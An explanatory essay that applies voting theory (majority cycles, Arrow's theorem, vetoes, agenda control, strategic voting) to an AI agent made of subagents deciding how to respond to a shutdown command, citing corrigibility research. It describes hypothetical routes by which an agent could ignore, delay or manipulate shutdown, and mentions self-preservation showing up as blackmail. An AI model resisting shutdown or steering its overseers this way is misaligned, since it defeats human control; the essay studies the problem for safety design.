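# Majority voting among an agent's subagents and control over its shutdown

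## Minds that decide by vote and the command to shut down

Some theories in psychology, economics and artificial intelligence describe a single mind as a group of *subagents*, parts that each have their own preferences and a say in what the whole does. In these theories, a person torn between going to bed and finishing a chapter has at least two subagents that want different things, and what the person does depends on how they settle the disagreement. If subagents settle their differences by voting, then the mathematics that economists and political scientists developed for elections and legislatures also applies to minds. One result is that a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and also C to A.

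This matters for artificial agents because the people in charge of one may need to switch it off. A *shutdown command* is their order for the agent to stop running. If an agent decides everything by a vote among its subagents, that vote also determines how it responds to a shutdown command.

### From Minsky's society to coalitional agency

The best-known account of a mind made of subagents is *The Society of Mind* (1986), in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky proposed building minds out of many small processes called agents, each mindless by itself. Lifting a cup of tea takes grasping agents that hold the cup, balancing agents that keep it level and thirst agents that prompt you to drink. Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003) traces the idea to a robot for copying towers of children's blocks, which Minsky and Seymour Papert worked on for years at MIT. They found that no single method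 was enough even for seeing the blocks.

The agents in Minsky's "society" do not vote. In *3.1 Conflict*, he imagines a child whose mind contains Builder, which stacks blocks, and Wrecker, which knocks them down. When the two disagree about whether the tower is high enough, their conflict weakens the agent above them, Play-with-Blocks, against rivals such as Play-with-Dolls. If the conflict continues, it weakens Play, one level further up, and Eat or Sleep may take over. MIT's *Glossary of Terms* for the book lists this as the Principle of Non-Compromise. In *ONR Final Report 1988*, written for the US Office of Naval Research, Minsky (1988) added that the parts of a mind use different internal languages and cannot understand one another. They exploit each other's effects, and managing agencies keep them from fighting over resources. This structure is closer to a firm with rival departments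 than to an assembly. Most of Minsky's agents are also too simple to hold a view on whether the whole mind should shut down.

The mathematician Kenneth May argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) that people who judge options by many criteria at once will often have circular preferences, which economists' utility functions cannot represent. A person who prefers one option to another when it ranks higher on most criteria is in effect taking a majority vote among the criteria. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause took up the same idea in a 1986 chapter on Goethe's Faust, the individual decision-taker and Arrow's theorem, the general proof that no voting rule satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions.

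More recent versions come from research on AI safety. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises a proposal by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that past rewards formed and that particular situations activate. Shards bid for plans, and a strong bid outweighs a weak one, so they compete by strength rather than by majority vote. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further in his post *Coalitional agency*, which treats an agent's goals as self-interested subagents that know something about their situation. Ngo grants that this is speculative, and less plausible the smaller the subagent. He also assumes that outside incentives shift the subagents' bargaining power without dictating what the whole agent does. One consequence for shutdown is that a subagent that sides with humans might gain influence because it could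 warn them about the others, even if it never did.

In 2025 Ngo added mechanisms by which the subagents of a coalitional agent would forecast through a prediction market, bid in auctions for control over actions, and vote on which values to pursue. They would vote on values because we can eventually check which forecast was right, but never which value was. Ngo prefers to decide the vote by drawing a ballot at random, not by majority. Nobody in this line of work, from Minsky on, has claimed that minds in general decide by majority rule.

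### Committees that someone built and committees that someone sees

An engineer can build an agent that decides by majority vote. Each module submits a ranking, and code counts the votes. Anyone with access can then read the rankings and the tally, and theorems about voting apply to the program as strictly as they apply to a town council. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* warns builders of such programs with the example of a software agent that must pick a holiday for Alice, Bob and Cory and finds that every option loses to another by two votes to one. The textbook advises that it may be better to tell the three that their preferences are incompatible. That is sensible for a holiday, but an agent that has received a shutdown command cannot avoid the choice by reporting a deadlock, because it must either keep running or shut down in the meantime.

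A trained neural network, by contrast, has no voting procedure written into it, and "its parts voted" is an observer's description of its behaviour. Some evidence supports this description. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared the written reasoning of two models trained to think before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with that of ordinary chat models from the same families on 8,262 problems. Another language model labelled the texts. After allowing for length, the share of texts that asked and answered their own questions was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for its ordinary counterpart, and the share that shifted perspective was about 21 points higher. The team also trained a small model with rewards only for correct and properly formatted answers, and it began to question itself and change viewpoint without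 being told to.

This is good evidence that such models reason in something like a conversation, but weak evidence that they decide by committee. Kim and colleagues define their "society of thought" as text that simulates an exchange between viewpoints. A viewpoint that appears for two sentences in a chemistry problem need not have a stable ranking of options, and no step in the process counts votes.

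The most developed mathematics for the trained case does without votes altogether. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each subagent $i$ as a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes, high where the subagent wants the outcome. As one example of such a hidden tendency they mention a leaning towards self-preservation, which could show up as blackmail when someone threatens a model with shutdown. The whole multiplies the distributions together, each raised to a weight $\beta_i$, and rescales by a constant $Z$ so that the result sums to one:

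$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

This rule, logarithmic pooling, follows from how developers train such networks. Training rewards a language model for the logarithm of the probability it gives to the text that actually comes next, so Lee and colleagues take the logarithm of $P_i$ as each subagent's utility. The weighted sum of these utilities, converted back into probabilities, gives the formula. Two subagents that disagree can sometimes both do better in the pool than alone, each judged by its own standards, but only if there are three or more possible outcomes. Majority voting, in contrast, starts to have problems when there are three outcomes.

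### What the shutdown problem asks of an agent

Why would an agent not simply stop when told? Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, give the standard answer: for almost any goal, an agent achieves more of it by continuing to run, so a capable agent has a reason to resist. They call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and they study the simplest form of correction, a button that turns the agent off. They ask five things of the agent's goals:

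1. The agent shuts down if the operators press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get someone else to.
4. It builds other agents, successors included, only if those obey shutdown commands too.
5. Apart from this, it gets on with its normal work.

Each of the five demands looks modest, but meeting them all at once is difficult. Suppose the agent scores points for normal work if nobody presses the button, and points for shutting down if somebody does. Let work be worth 10 points, shutdown 2, and the chance of a press one half. The agent then expects 6 points. If it can give up one point to make the press impossible, it gets 9, so it does. Raising the reward for shutdown to 20 reverses the incentive. The agent now expects 15 points if it doesn't interfere and 20 if it ensures that the button is pressed,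 perhaps by alarming the operators.

The obvious repair is to compensate the agent so that it expects the same score whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues show that this meets the first demand and removes the incentive to spend resources on tricks like these. But the compensated agent will make no effort to ensure that the machines it builds obey the button, since it is compensated for that loss as well. It also has an incentive to tie the button to chance events. Suppose a coin toss gives it 10 points on heads and none on tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 points, but building an arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because the agent values every plan as if the button will not be pressed, and with the arm in place, the button goes unpressed only on heads. The repair therefore fails the fourth demand outright and allows violations of the second and third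 to return.

These results concern an agent with one set of goals. When a committee of subagents decides by vote, the demands apply to its votes. The first applies to the vote after the shutdown command arrives. The second and third apply to every earlier vote in which a subagent could try to prevent the command because it expects to lose from shutdown, or bring it about because it expects to gain. The fourth applies to votes on what to build, which might include a new agent with a different committee.

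Soares and colleagues also point out that "shut down" is vague. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it abandoned the controls of its heavy machinery at once, while shutting everything down safely might keep parts of the agent running for days. Subagents that decide by vote can therefore disagree about how to obey the command.

### Three subagents and a circle

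An agent might be in the middle of a task when a shutdown command arrives. It could then STOP at once, FINISH the task and then stop, or CONTINUE as if nothing had happened. Three subagents rank these options.

The deference subagent wants to obey the people in charge as soon as possible, so it ranks STOP > FINISH > CONTINUE. The task subagent cares about the work, so it ranks FINISH > CONTINUE > STOP. The verification subagent ranks CONTINUE > STOP > FINISH. It puts CONTINUE first because it doubts that the command is genuine. It puts FINISH last because it thinks a slow wind-down is the least secure option, since a forger would then be dealing with a system that is only half shut down.

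The list of all subagents' rankings is the *profile*. A *pairwise majority vote* is a vote between two options, won by the one that more than half of the subagents prefer. Three options make three such votes:

| Vote | Deference | Task | Verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP or FINISH | STOP | FINISH | STOP | STOP, 2–1 |
| FINISH or CONTINUE | FINISH | FINISH | CONTINUE | FINISH, 2–1 |
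| CONTINUE or STOP | STOP | CONTINUE | CONTINUE | CONTINUE, 2–1 |

In pairwise majority votes, STOP beats FINISH, FINISH beats CONTINUE, and CONTINUE beats STOP. This is a *majority cycle*. The committee therefore has no *Condorcet winner*, meaning an option that beats every other option in such votes. The cycle arises even though each subagent's ranking is consistent, because a different pair of subagents forms the majority in each vote.

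The cycle also depends on the verification subagent ranking STOP above FINISH. If it ranked FINISH above STOP, FINISH would beat both other options and there would be no cycle. How often real rankings produce a cycle is an empirical question.

Majority preferences cannot form a circle when there are only two options. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, sets out Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that treats voters alike, treats options alike, never counts a vote against the option it supports, and deadlocks only in ties that a single changed vote would break. Majority rule can still fail at shutdown without any paradox, just because most of the subagents do not want to stop. If FINISH is removed from the list in the example, the committee votes two to one to ignore the command.

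When there is a circle, the voting procedure has to break it. The *agenda* is the list of options put to a vote and their order. The *agenda setter*, who may be a subagent or an outside party, chooses the agenda, and in a circle that choice can decide the result. The *default* is what the agent does if no proposal passes. For a running agent, it might well be CONTINUE unless the designers specify otherwise. A *veto* is one subagent's power to block a change from the default. Every subagent has a veto under a unanimity rule, so if the default is CONTINUE, either the task subagent or the verification subagent could prevent the agent from stopping immediately.

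The table assumes *sincere voting*, in which a subagent votes at each step for whichever of the two options it prefers. A subagent that can foresee later steps may do better by *strategic voting*, which means voting against its true ranking to get a better final result.

None of this automatically applies to a network that pools its subagents in the way Lee and colleagues describe. If each subagent in the example gives its first choice a probability of 0.6, its second 0.3 and its third 0.1, and all have equal weight, the pool gives each option a third. If the deference subagent's preference is stronger, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, STOP rises to about 41 percent and the other two options get about 30 percent each. Because a pool gives every option a single number, options can tie but their ranking cannot form a cycle, and a stronger preference breaks the tie. Cycles are a danger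 for agents that compare options by majority, so someone who suspects a cycle in a trained system first has to show that the system compares options in something like this way.

Shutdown raises three questions for agents that decide by majority vote among their subagents. Can a shutdown command get caught in a voting cycle, so that the subagents' preferences alone do not settle whether the agent stops? Can one faction steer the response by controlling the agenda? Can a single subagent steer the response by misreporting its preferences?

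## Whether majority votes give a consistent ranking

### Two options

A cycle needs at least three options, so a bare vote on whether to stop or keep running is safe from one.

May's 1952 theorem shows that simple majority is the only rule for a vote between stopping and continuing that meets three conditions. Let $d_i$ be $+1$ if subagent $i$ votes to stop, $-1$ if it votes to continue and $0$ if it abstains, and let $F(d_1,\dots,d_n)$ be the committee's verdict on the same scale, with $0$ for a tie. In the terms used in *The Condorcet set* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2014), the rule must be anonymous (exchanging two subagents' votes leaves $F$ the same), neutral ($F(-d)=-F(d)$) and positively responsive (if the verdict is STOP or a tie, and one subagent moves towards STOP while the others stay put, the new verdict is STOP).

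The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side matters. If the numbers are equal, reversing every vote leaves them equal, so $F=-F$ and the verdict must be a tie. One more vote for STOP then breaks the tie in favour of STOP, and further votes for STOP do not change that verdict. By neutrality, the same holds for CONTINUE.

For a shutdown command, two of these conditions are questionable. Neutrality gives stopping no advantage over continuing, and anonymity gives the deference subagent no more say than the task subagent. A designer who thinks failing to stop is much worse than stopping needlessly has a reason to drop one of these conditions, and May's theorem then no longer supports majority rule.

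Two options are also only safe if the committee votes on nothing else. Suppose the agent should stop if and only if the command is genuine and the task is safe to interrupt, and the subagents vote on all three questions:

| | Genuine? | Safe to interrupt? | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | yes | yes | yes |
| Task | yes | no | no |
| Verification | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

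Each subagent is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for stopping and refuses to stop. Nehring and colleagues study what happens when a committee votes on such questions one at a time and treats earlier answers as binding. If the subagents vote on the two reasons first, the agent has to stop. If they vote on stopping first, the agent continues, and they must then reject one of the reasons that a majority accepts. So even a yes-or-no decision can depend on the order of votes if the subagents also vote on the reasons for it.

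### Any pattern is possible

With three or more options, majority votes can produce cycles, and in fact any pattern at all. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that if you write down a winner for every pair of options, in any way you like, some committee of consistent voters produces exactly those results. His construction adds two voters for each pair. If $x$ is supposed to beat $y$, and $z_1,\dots,z_k$ are the other options, the two voters rank them as follows:

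$$x \succ y \succ z_1 \succ \dots \succ z_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_k \succ \dots \succ z_1 \succ x \succ y$$

Both voters put $x$ above $y$. They disagree on every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. Once every pair has its two voters, the intended winner of each pair wins by two votes.

This takes $n(n-1)$ voters for $n$ options, which is 6 for three options and 42 for seven. Much smaller committees are enough. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) cites earlier proofs that the number needed grows only in proportion to $n/\log n$. Three voters can produce every pattern on up to seven options, but not every pattern on eight. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) shows by computer search that five voters can produce every pattern on up to twelve options, and gives patterns on 22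 options that they cannot produce. An agent will often have seven or fewer possible responses to a shutdown command, so three subagents are enough to produce any pattern of majorities among those responses.

McGarvey's theorem also makes it hard to detect a committee from outside, because any pattern of choices between pairs of options could come from some committee's majority votes. Whether an agent's choices are cyclic or consistent therefore doesn't show whether it votes. Pairwise choices can test this only if the number of subagents is limited. For example, an agent with three subagents that vote by majority could not produce certain patterns of pairwise choices among eight options.

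### Arrow's theorem

A rule other than majority voting could turn any set of subagents' rankings into a consistent ranking for the whole agent, but in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every such rule violates some other condition that looks reasonable.

Write $xR_iy$ if subagent $i$ ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$, and $xP_iy$ if it ranks $x$ strictly higher. $R$ and $P$ without a subscript stand for the ranking of the whole, and $f$ is the rule that derives $R$ from the profile. These are the five conditions in the modern form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014):

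| Condition | In symbols | As a claim about subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | $f(R_1,\dots,R_n)$ exists for every list of rankings | Any subagent might have any ranking, whatever the others have |
| Social ordering | $xRy$ or $yRx$; and if $xRy$ and $yRz$, then $xRz$ | The whole can rank all options, perhaps with ties, and never in a circle |
| Weak Pareto | If $xP_iy$ for every $i$, then $xPy$ | The whole shares any preference that all subagents share |
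| Non-dictatorship | No $d$ exists such that, for all $x$, $y$ and all profiles, $xP_dy$ implies $xPy$ | No subagent gets its way on every pair whatever the others want |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If $R_i$ and $R'_i$ agree on $x$ and $y$ for every $i$, then $R$ and $R'$ agree on $x$ and $y$ | How the whole ranks STOP against CONTINUE depends only on how subagents rank those two |

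Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. With three or more subagents, majority rule fails only social ordering. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) proves a form of the theorem in which any rule that meets the other four conditions turns some profile into a circle of collective preferences, though the circle may include ties.

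Some of Arrow's conditions become easier or harder to defend when the voters are parts of an agent that should obey a shutdown command. Weak Pareto, which seems harmless for citizens, requires the agent to prefer continuing to shutting down if every subagent does. A designer who wants the agent to stop even then has to reject the condition. Social ordering is easier to defend for a mind than for a society. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied to groups a standard of rationality that belongs to individuals, but this objection is much weaker when the group makes up a single agent.

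### The proof by decisive groups

A group of subagents is *decisive* for $x$ over $y$ if the agent ranks $x$ above $y$ whenever every member of the group does. By weak Pareto, all the subagents together are decisive for every pair. The proof assumes unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto and independence, and shrinks this group until one subagent is left.

1. *Power over one pair spreads to every pair.* Suppose a group gets its way on $x$ over $y$ even when everyone outside it prefers $y$. Take a third option $z$. Let the members rank $x \succ y \succ z$, and let everyone else put $y$ above both $x$ and $z$. The whole ranks $x$ above $y$ because the group gets its way, and $y$ above $z$ because everyone does. By social ordering, it ranks $x$ above $z$. The outsiders may rank $x$ and $z$ either way, and by independence the position of $y$ is irrelevant to that pair, so the group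 is decisive for $x$ over $z$. *Arrow's Theorem by Arrow Theory* (2014) uses a profile of this kind, in which the outsiders rank $y \succ z \succ x$. A mirror-image argument makes the group decisive for $z$ over $y$, and repeating the two moves covers every pair.

2. *Any decisive group of two or more contains a smaller one.* Suppose the deference and verification subagents together are decisive. Deference ranks STOP > FINISH > CONTINUE, verification ranks CONTINUE > STOP > FINISH, and the task subagent ranks FINISH > CONTINUE > STOP. The first two agree on STOP over FINISH, so the whole ranks STOP above FINISH. If it also ranks CONTINUE above FINISH, it sides with verification against the other two. If it does not, then FINISH is at least as high as CONTINUE, which puts STOP above CONTINUE, and only deference wants that. In both cases one subagent has won a pair against everyone else. By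 independence it wins that pair whenever the same subagents line up in the same way, so by step 1 it is decisive for every pair. For a larger group, split it in two and give each part one of these rankings.

3. *Repeat step 2.* The number of subagents is finite, so the process ends with a decisive group of one, which is a dictator.

With the profile in step 2, majority rule ranks each pair of options the way two of the three subagents rank it, and the results form a cycle. Any rule that avoids the cycle must side with one subagent against the other two on at least one pair.

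*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) describes the result in terms of "large" groups, meaning groups whose shared preference for $x$ over $y$ becomes the preference of the whole. Under Arrow's conditions, these groups form an ultrafilter, a strict way of sorting groups into large and small. In a finite committee, every ultrafilter counts a group as large exactly when it contains one particular subagent.

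For shutdown, step 1 matters more than the conclusion. It shows that if the rule meets the other conditions, a subagent that alone decides between one pair of options must also decide between every other pair. A designer therefore can't let the deference subagent alone decide between STOP and CONTINUE while settling everything else by an ordinary vote. The designer could take the decision to stop out of the vote, or give up one of the conditions.

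However, a dictator in Arrow's sense need not be in control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three with a member, Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and copies whoever sits nearest. Two of the three rankings are then always identical, so Zelig is always on the winning side and counts as a dictator, although he leads nobody. Similarly, an engineer who finds that an agent always does what its deference subagent prefers can't tell from this alone whether that subagent controls the agent or follows the other subagents.

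### Settling for less than a full ranking

To act, an agent needs only an option that no other option beats, not a complete ranking. *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions* (Kretz and Puppe, 2025) sets out two weaker standards. A collective preference is *quasi-transitive* if its strict preferences are transitive, even if its ties are not. It is *acyclic* if its strict preferences contain no cycle. Acyclicity is the minimum an agent needs, because every finite menu has an unbeaten option exactly when the preference is acyclic.

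Quasi-transitivity allows rules without a dictator, but Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that they are all oligarchies. Under each such rule, a fixed group, the oligarchs, has special power. The whole prefers $x$ to $y$ if all the oligarchs do, and never prefers $x$ to $y if even one of them prefers $y$. John Weymark later proved a similar result for rules that may leave some options unranked. Ties and gaps stop the proof of Arrow's theorem at step 2, since the whole need not rank either CONTINUE or FINISH above the other, and no lone subagent wins. Decisive groups still shrink, but only down to the smallest one, which *Arrovian juntas* identifies with the oligarchy. Each member has a veto because, if the others could overrule it, they would be decisive without it, and the smallest decisive group would not include it.

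If all three subagents in the example are oligarchs, every pair of options is tied. For instance, the deference subagent blocks any preference for CONTINUE over STOP, and the task and verification subagents block the opposite preference. The resulting ranking is consistent but doesn't favor any option, so the agent follows its default.

Relaxing independence instead does not remove the vetoes. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) considers rules that allow a strict collective preference to become a tie, but not to reverse, when only the "irrelevant" rankings change. With four or more options, a transitive rule of this kind that satisfies the Pareto condition still gives each subagent in some group a veto.

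Acyclicity is weaker than quasi-transitivity, but requiring it can still give a subagent a veto. *Some new impossibility theorems* (Ferejohn and Grether, 1977) summarises a result that Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1972 for more than two options. If the collective preference is acyclic for every profile, and the rule meets the Pareto condition, independence and May's positive responsiveness, then some subagent $i$ is a vetoer, meaning that $xP_iy$ always implies $xRy$. Positive responsiveness is one of the conditions that single out majority rule when there are two options.

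Without positive responsiveness, the number of options matters. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) presents a theorem by Julian Blau and Rajat Deb for acyclic rules that satisfy independence, treat all options alike and never count support against an option. If the voters are divided into as many groups as there are options, at least one group has a veto. If there are at least as many options as voters, at least one individual voter has a veto. For example, with three subagents and three options, a rule that gave no subagent a veto would let any two overrule the third, and the rankings in step 2 would again produce a cycle.

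Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, dropped the requirement to treat options alike. They found that when there are more options than voters, some voter can still veto a minimum number of the pairwise decisions, which depends on how many options and voters there are. *Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) extends such results to committees with fewer options than voters by considering vetoes held by groups instead of individuals.

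Control over shutdown depends on which subagent is the vetoer, and none of these theorems identifies it. No option can beat a full vetoer's first choice. If the deference subagent is the vetoer, STOP is always acceptable, although other options may tie with it. If the task subagent is the vetoer, the committee can never strictly prefer STOP to FINISH while that subagent wants to finish.

Another way out is to stop requiring that choices from large menus follow from choices between pairs. Kretz and Puppe illustrate this with the Borda count, which gives an option points for its place in each ranking. Suppose that two of seven subagents rank CONTINUE > STOP > FINISH, two rank FINISH > CONTINUE > STOP, and three rank STOP > FINISH > CONTINUE. With two points for first place and one for second, STOP wins with 8 points to 7 for FINISH and 6 for CONTINUE. Without FINISH on the menu, CONTINUE beats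 STOP by four to three, so removing an option that the agent would not have chosen makes it keep running.

Kretz and Puppe also tried weaker requirements for consistency between choices from different menus, along with a stricter form of independence than Arrow's. One of these weaker requirements is *path independence*, which means that an agent gets the same result whether it chooses from the whole menu at once or splits the menu into parts, chooses from each, and then chooses among the winners. The rules that preserve path independence are again oligarchies.

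### What a cycle costs

Circular preferences break path independence because the agent's final choice can depend on which options it compares first, even when the subagents and options stay the same. Suppose the agent in the example first compares STOP with FINISH and FINISH with CONTINUE. STOP and FINISH win these votes, and STOP wins the final vote between them. If the agent instead starts by comparing CONTINUE with STOP and FINISH with CONTINUE, the winners are CONTINUE and FINISH, and FINISH wins the final vote.

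A cycle can also cost the agent resources. Marginal Revolution's *Popularizing Arrow’s Theorem II* (2010) describes a shopper whose preferences go round in a circle, so that a supermarket can take all his money by selling him one swap after another. Economists call this a *money pump*. Suppose our agent plans to FINISH, and an outsider who controls its computing budget offers to change the plan for a small fee:

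| Offer | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| From FINISH to STOP | Deference, verification | Task |
| From STOP to CONTINUE | Task, verification | Deference |
| From CONTINUE to FINISH | Deference, task | Verification |

If the fee is small enough, each offer passes by two votes to one. After three offers, the agent is back to its original plan and has paid three fees. Every subagent is worse off by its own standards, although a majority approved every offer.

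The pump works on subagents that vote sincerely on each offer, but a committee that foresees the whole series of offers can refuse the first. The pump also needs options that the agent can reverse, and an agent that has shut down cannot vote to restart. An outsider can therefore pump the agent only by getting it to switch plans before it carries any of them out. But the agent keeps running while it switches, so someone who wants to delay a shutdown could gain from the cycle without collecting any fee.

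### Whether the theorem applies inside one mind

Arrow wrote about societies, but a person cannot meet all five of his conditions either if the person's different points of view take the place of the voters, as in Steedman and Krause's chapter on Faust. Someone who always ranks options consistently must then have a dominant point of view or violate one of the other conditions.

Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, questioned the related assumption that the theory of individual choice has fewer problems than the theory of group choice. The theory of individual choice usually assumes that a person's choices reflect one underlying set of values, measurable on a single scale of utility. If a person's parts conflict, there may be no such scale. In a 1993 reply, *Are There Internal Prisoner's Dilemmas?*, J. Moreh asked whether one person's parts can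 each do what is best for themselves and all end up worse off.

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 1985 and 1989 that Arrow's theorem does not apply when the "voters" are moral values within one person. Voters can change their minds, but a value such as fairness can rank a given set of options in only one way. It therefore makes no sense to require a rule that could handle every possible ranking by fairness, and the theorem depends on that requirement, which is called unrestricted domain. The philosopher Michael Morreau has made a similar objection about scientists who choose between theories by criteria such as simplicity and accuracy.

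How far Hurley's argument covers subagents depends on what they are. A module that always ranks plans by energy use is like one of her values. A subagent that learns, or that changes its ranking when new evidence suggests a command is forged, is more like a voter. The options also raise a problem, because STOP, FINISH and CONTINUE are labels. "Finish" might mean two more minutes of sorting files or six more hours of driving a truck, and even a fixed criterion will rank these differently against stopping. If the labels count as the options, a designer has to prepare for many profiles after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises against reading Arrow's options as labels. Doing so here would make independence unreasonable, because the agent would have to treat stopping the truck and stopping the sorting alike whenever its subagents ranked the labels the same way.

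Even where Hurley is right, her argument only removes the proof that *every* rule must go wrong for some profile. Majority rule can still go wrong for the profile an agent actually has. An example in Gaertner's *Kenneth Arrow’s impossibility theorem* (2018) shows that three fixed criteria are enough to produce a cycle. An engineer compares four designs of increasing power, $a$ to $d$. Weight ranks them $a \succ b \succ c \succ d$, power-to-weight ratio ranks them $c \succ b \succ d \succ a$, and cost ranks them $d \succ a \succ b \succ c$. By two criteria to one, $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $d$, and $d$ beats $a$.

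Gaertner's example was a response to the engineers Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson, who had argued that Arrow's theorem is no threat to engineering because engineering criteria have a simple form, such as "less is better" or "closer to the target is better". The example shows that several simple criteria can still produce a circular ranking when combined.

Conitzer (2014), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, points out that a designer can require voters to report rankings of a kind that never produces cycles, but notes that voters with other preferences then have to misreport them. In the shutdown example, forbidding subagents to rank FINISH last would be enough to prevent a cycle. If the verification subagent then submitted CONTINUE > FINISH > STOP, FINISH would win. The agent would be doing what that subagent considers the least secure option, and the vote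 would not show its concern.

A different reply is that one mind can compare the strengths of its parts' preferences. Arrow left strength of preference out because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring each voter's strength of preference is not enough to escape the impossibility. The strengths must also be comparable between voters. Such comparisons are hard to make between two strangers, but less hard between modules that share a designer or a training process. The pooling formula of Lee and colleagues makes them through its weights.

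In the philosophy of science, Samir Okasha gives the example of a Bayesian scientist, who multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability of the evidence given that theory. Each factor ranks the theories, and because both are numbers on a fixed scale, their product gives a consistent overall ranking. Jacob Stegenga objects that in most cases of scientific interest we only have rankings by each criterion, with no common scale. The same concern applies to subagents, because the fact that a network computes a probability as a number doesn't settle whether that number can represent how much a subagent wants something.

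Where a common scale exists, whoever sets it has great influence over shutdown. Suppose the subagents score the options as follows, and the agent picks the highest total:

| | STOP | FINISH | CONTINUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Task | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Verification | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Total with deference counted double | 24 | 20 | 16 |

With equal weights, the agent ignores the shutdown command. If the deference subagent's scores count double, the agent stops at once. Both rankings are consistent, and each subagent's scores are the same in both cases, so the different outcome comes entirely from the weights.

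Grading options takes less information than scoring them. Each subagent could call an option "good", "acceptable" or "terrible", and the agent could rank options by their middle grade. With an odd number of subagents, at least three, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, and late in life Arrow acknowledged that his theorem did not cover such methods. The method only works if the subagents use the grades in the same way. Morreau showed in 2016 that if their thresholds for "acceptable" may differ widely, the grades carry no more information than plain rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies again. There is no particular reason to expect separately trained subagents to share a threshold, so a designer would have to calibrate them first.

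## How control over the order of votes decides the outcome

### Three orders and six results

An agent that receives a shutdown command will rarely hold a vote between every pair of options, because shorter procedures exist. Under the *amendment procedure*, which English-speaking parliaments use, the subagents vote between two options, then between the winner and the next option, until no options remain. The winner of the last vote is the outcome. Three options take only two votes, so the subagents never hold the third vote that would complete a cycle of majority preferences. The agenda setter only has to decide which option to hold back for the second vote.

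In the example, majorities prefer STOP to FINISH, FINISH to CONTINUE and CONTINUE to STOP. The order then decides the result:

| First vote | Second vote | Result of sincere voting | Result of strategic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP or FINISH | Winner or CONTINUE | CONTINUE | FINISH |
| FINISH or CONTINUE | Winner or STOP | STOP | CONTINUE |
| CONTINUE or STOP | Winner or FINISH | FINISH | STOP |

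If the subagents vote sincerely, the option that the setter holds back always wins, because the first vote eliminates the only option that could beat it.

The results of strategic voting come from *backward induction*, which means working out the last vote first and reasoning back from there. Robin Farquharson applied this to committees in *Theory of Voting* (1969). *Cycle avoiding trajectories, strategic agendas, and the duality of memory and foresight* (Miller, Grofman and Feld, 1990) describes it as voting with foresight. In the first row, the second vote is the last, so every subagent votes sincerely in it. CONTINUE would beat STOP in that vote but lose to FINISH. The first vote, nominally between STOP and FINISH, therefore decides between CONTINUE and FINISH. The deference and task subagents both prefer FINISH to CONTINUE, so they vote for FINISH, and it wins both votes.

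The deference subagent has now voted against STOP, its first choice, because STOP would have lost the second vote. In each row, exactly one subagent departs from its sincere vote, and this changes the result. (By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, nearly every voting rule for three or more options sometimes gives a voter a reason to do this.) A setter who wants the agent to stop therefore needs to know whether the subagents vote sincerely or look ahead. If it expects sincere voting and holds STOP back until the second vote, but the task subagent looks ahead, the agent continues. Laboratory experiments can test how far ahead human voters look.

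Parliaments normally vote on the status quo last. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that this severely restricts the agenda setter, since the result must be either the status quo or something that beats it. If the agent's default is CONTINUE, only FINISH beats it, so the committee will either finish the task or carry on, and no setter can get it to stop at once. The rule that limits a chair's power over a legislature would here make a running agent harder to shut down.

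### Which options an agenda can reach

When three options form a circle, some agenda reaches each of them, whether or not the subagents look ahead. With four options, foresight can make a difference. Suppose the agent can also SAVE its work for a few minutes and then stop. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, give an example with four policies. With shutdown options in place of their letters, the voters' rankings are:

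| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | STOP > CONTINUE > FINISH > SAVE |
| Subagent 2 | FINISH > SAVE > STOP > CONTINUE |
| Subagent 3 | SAVE > STOP > CONTINUE > FINISH |

All three subagents prefer STOP to CONTINUE. By two votes to one, SAVE beats STOP and CONTINUE, STOP and CONTINUE each beat FINISH, and FINISH beats SAVE.

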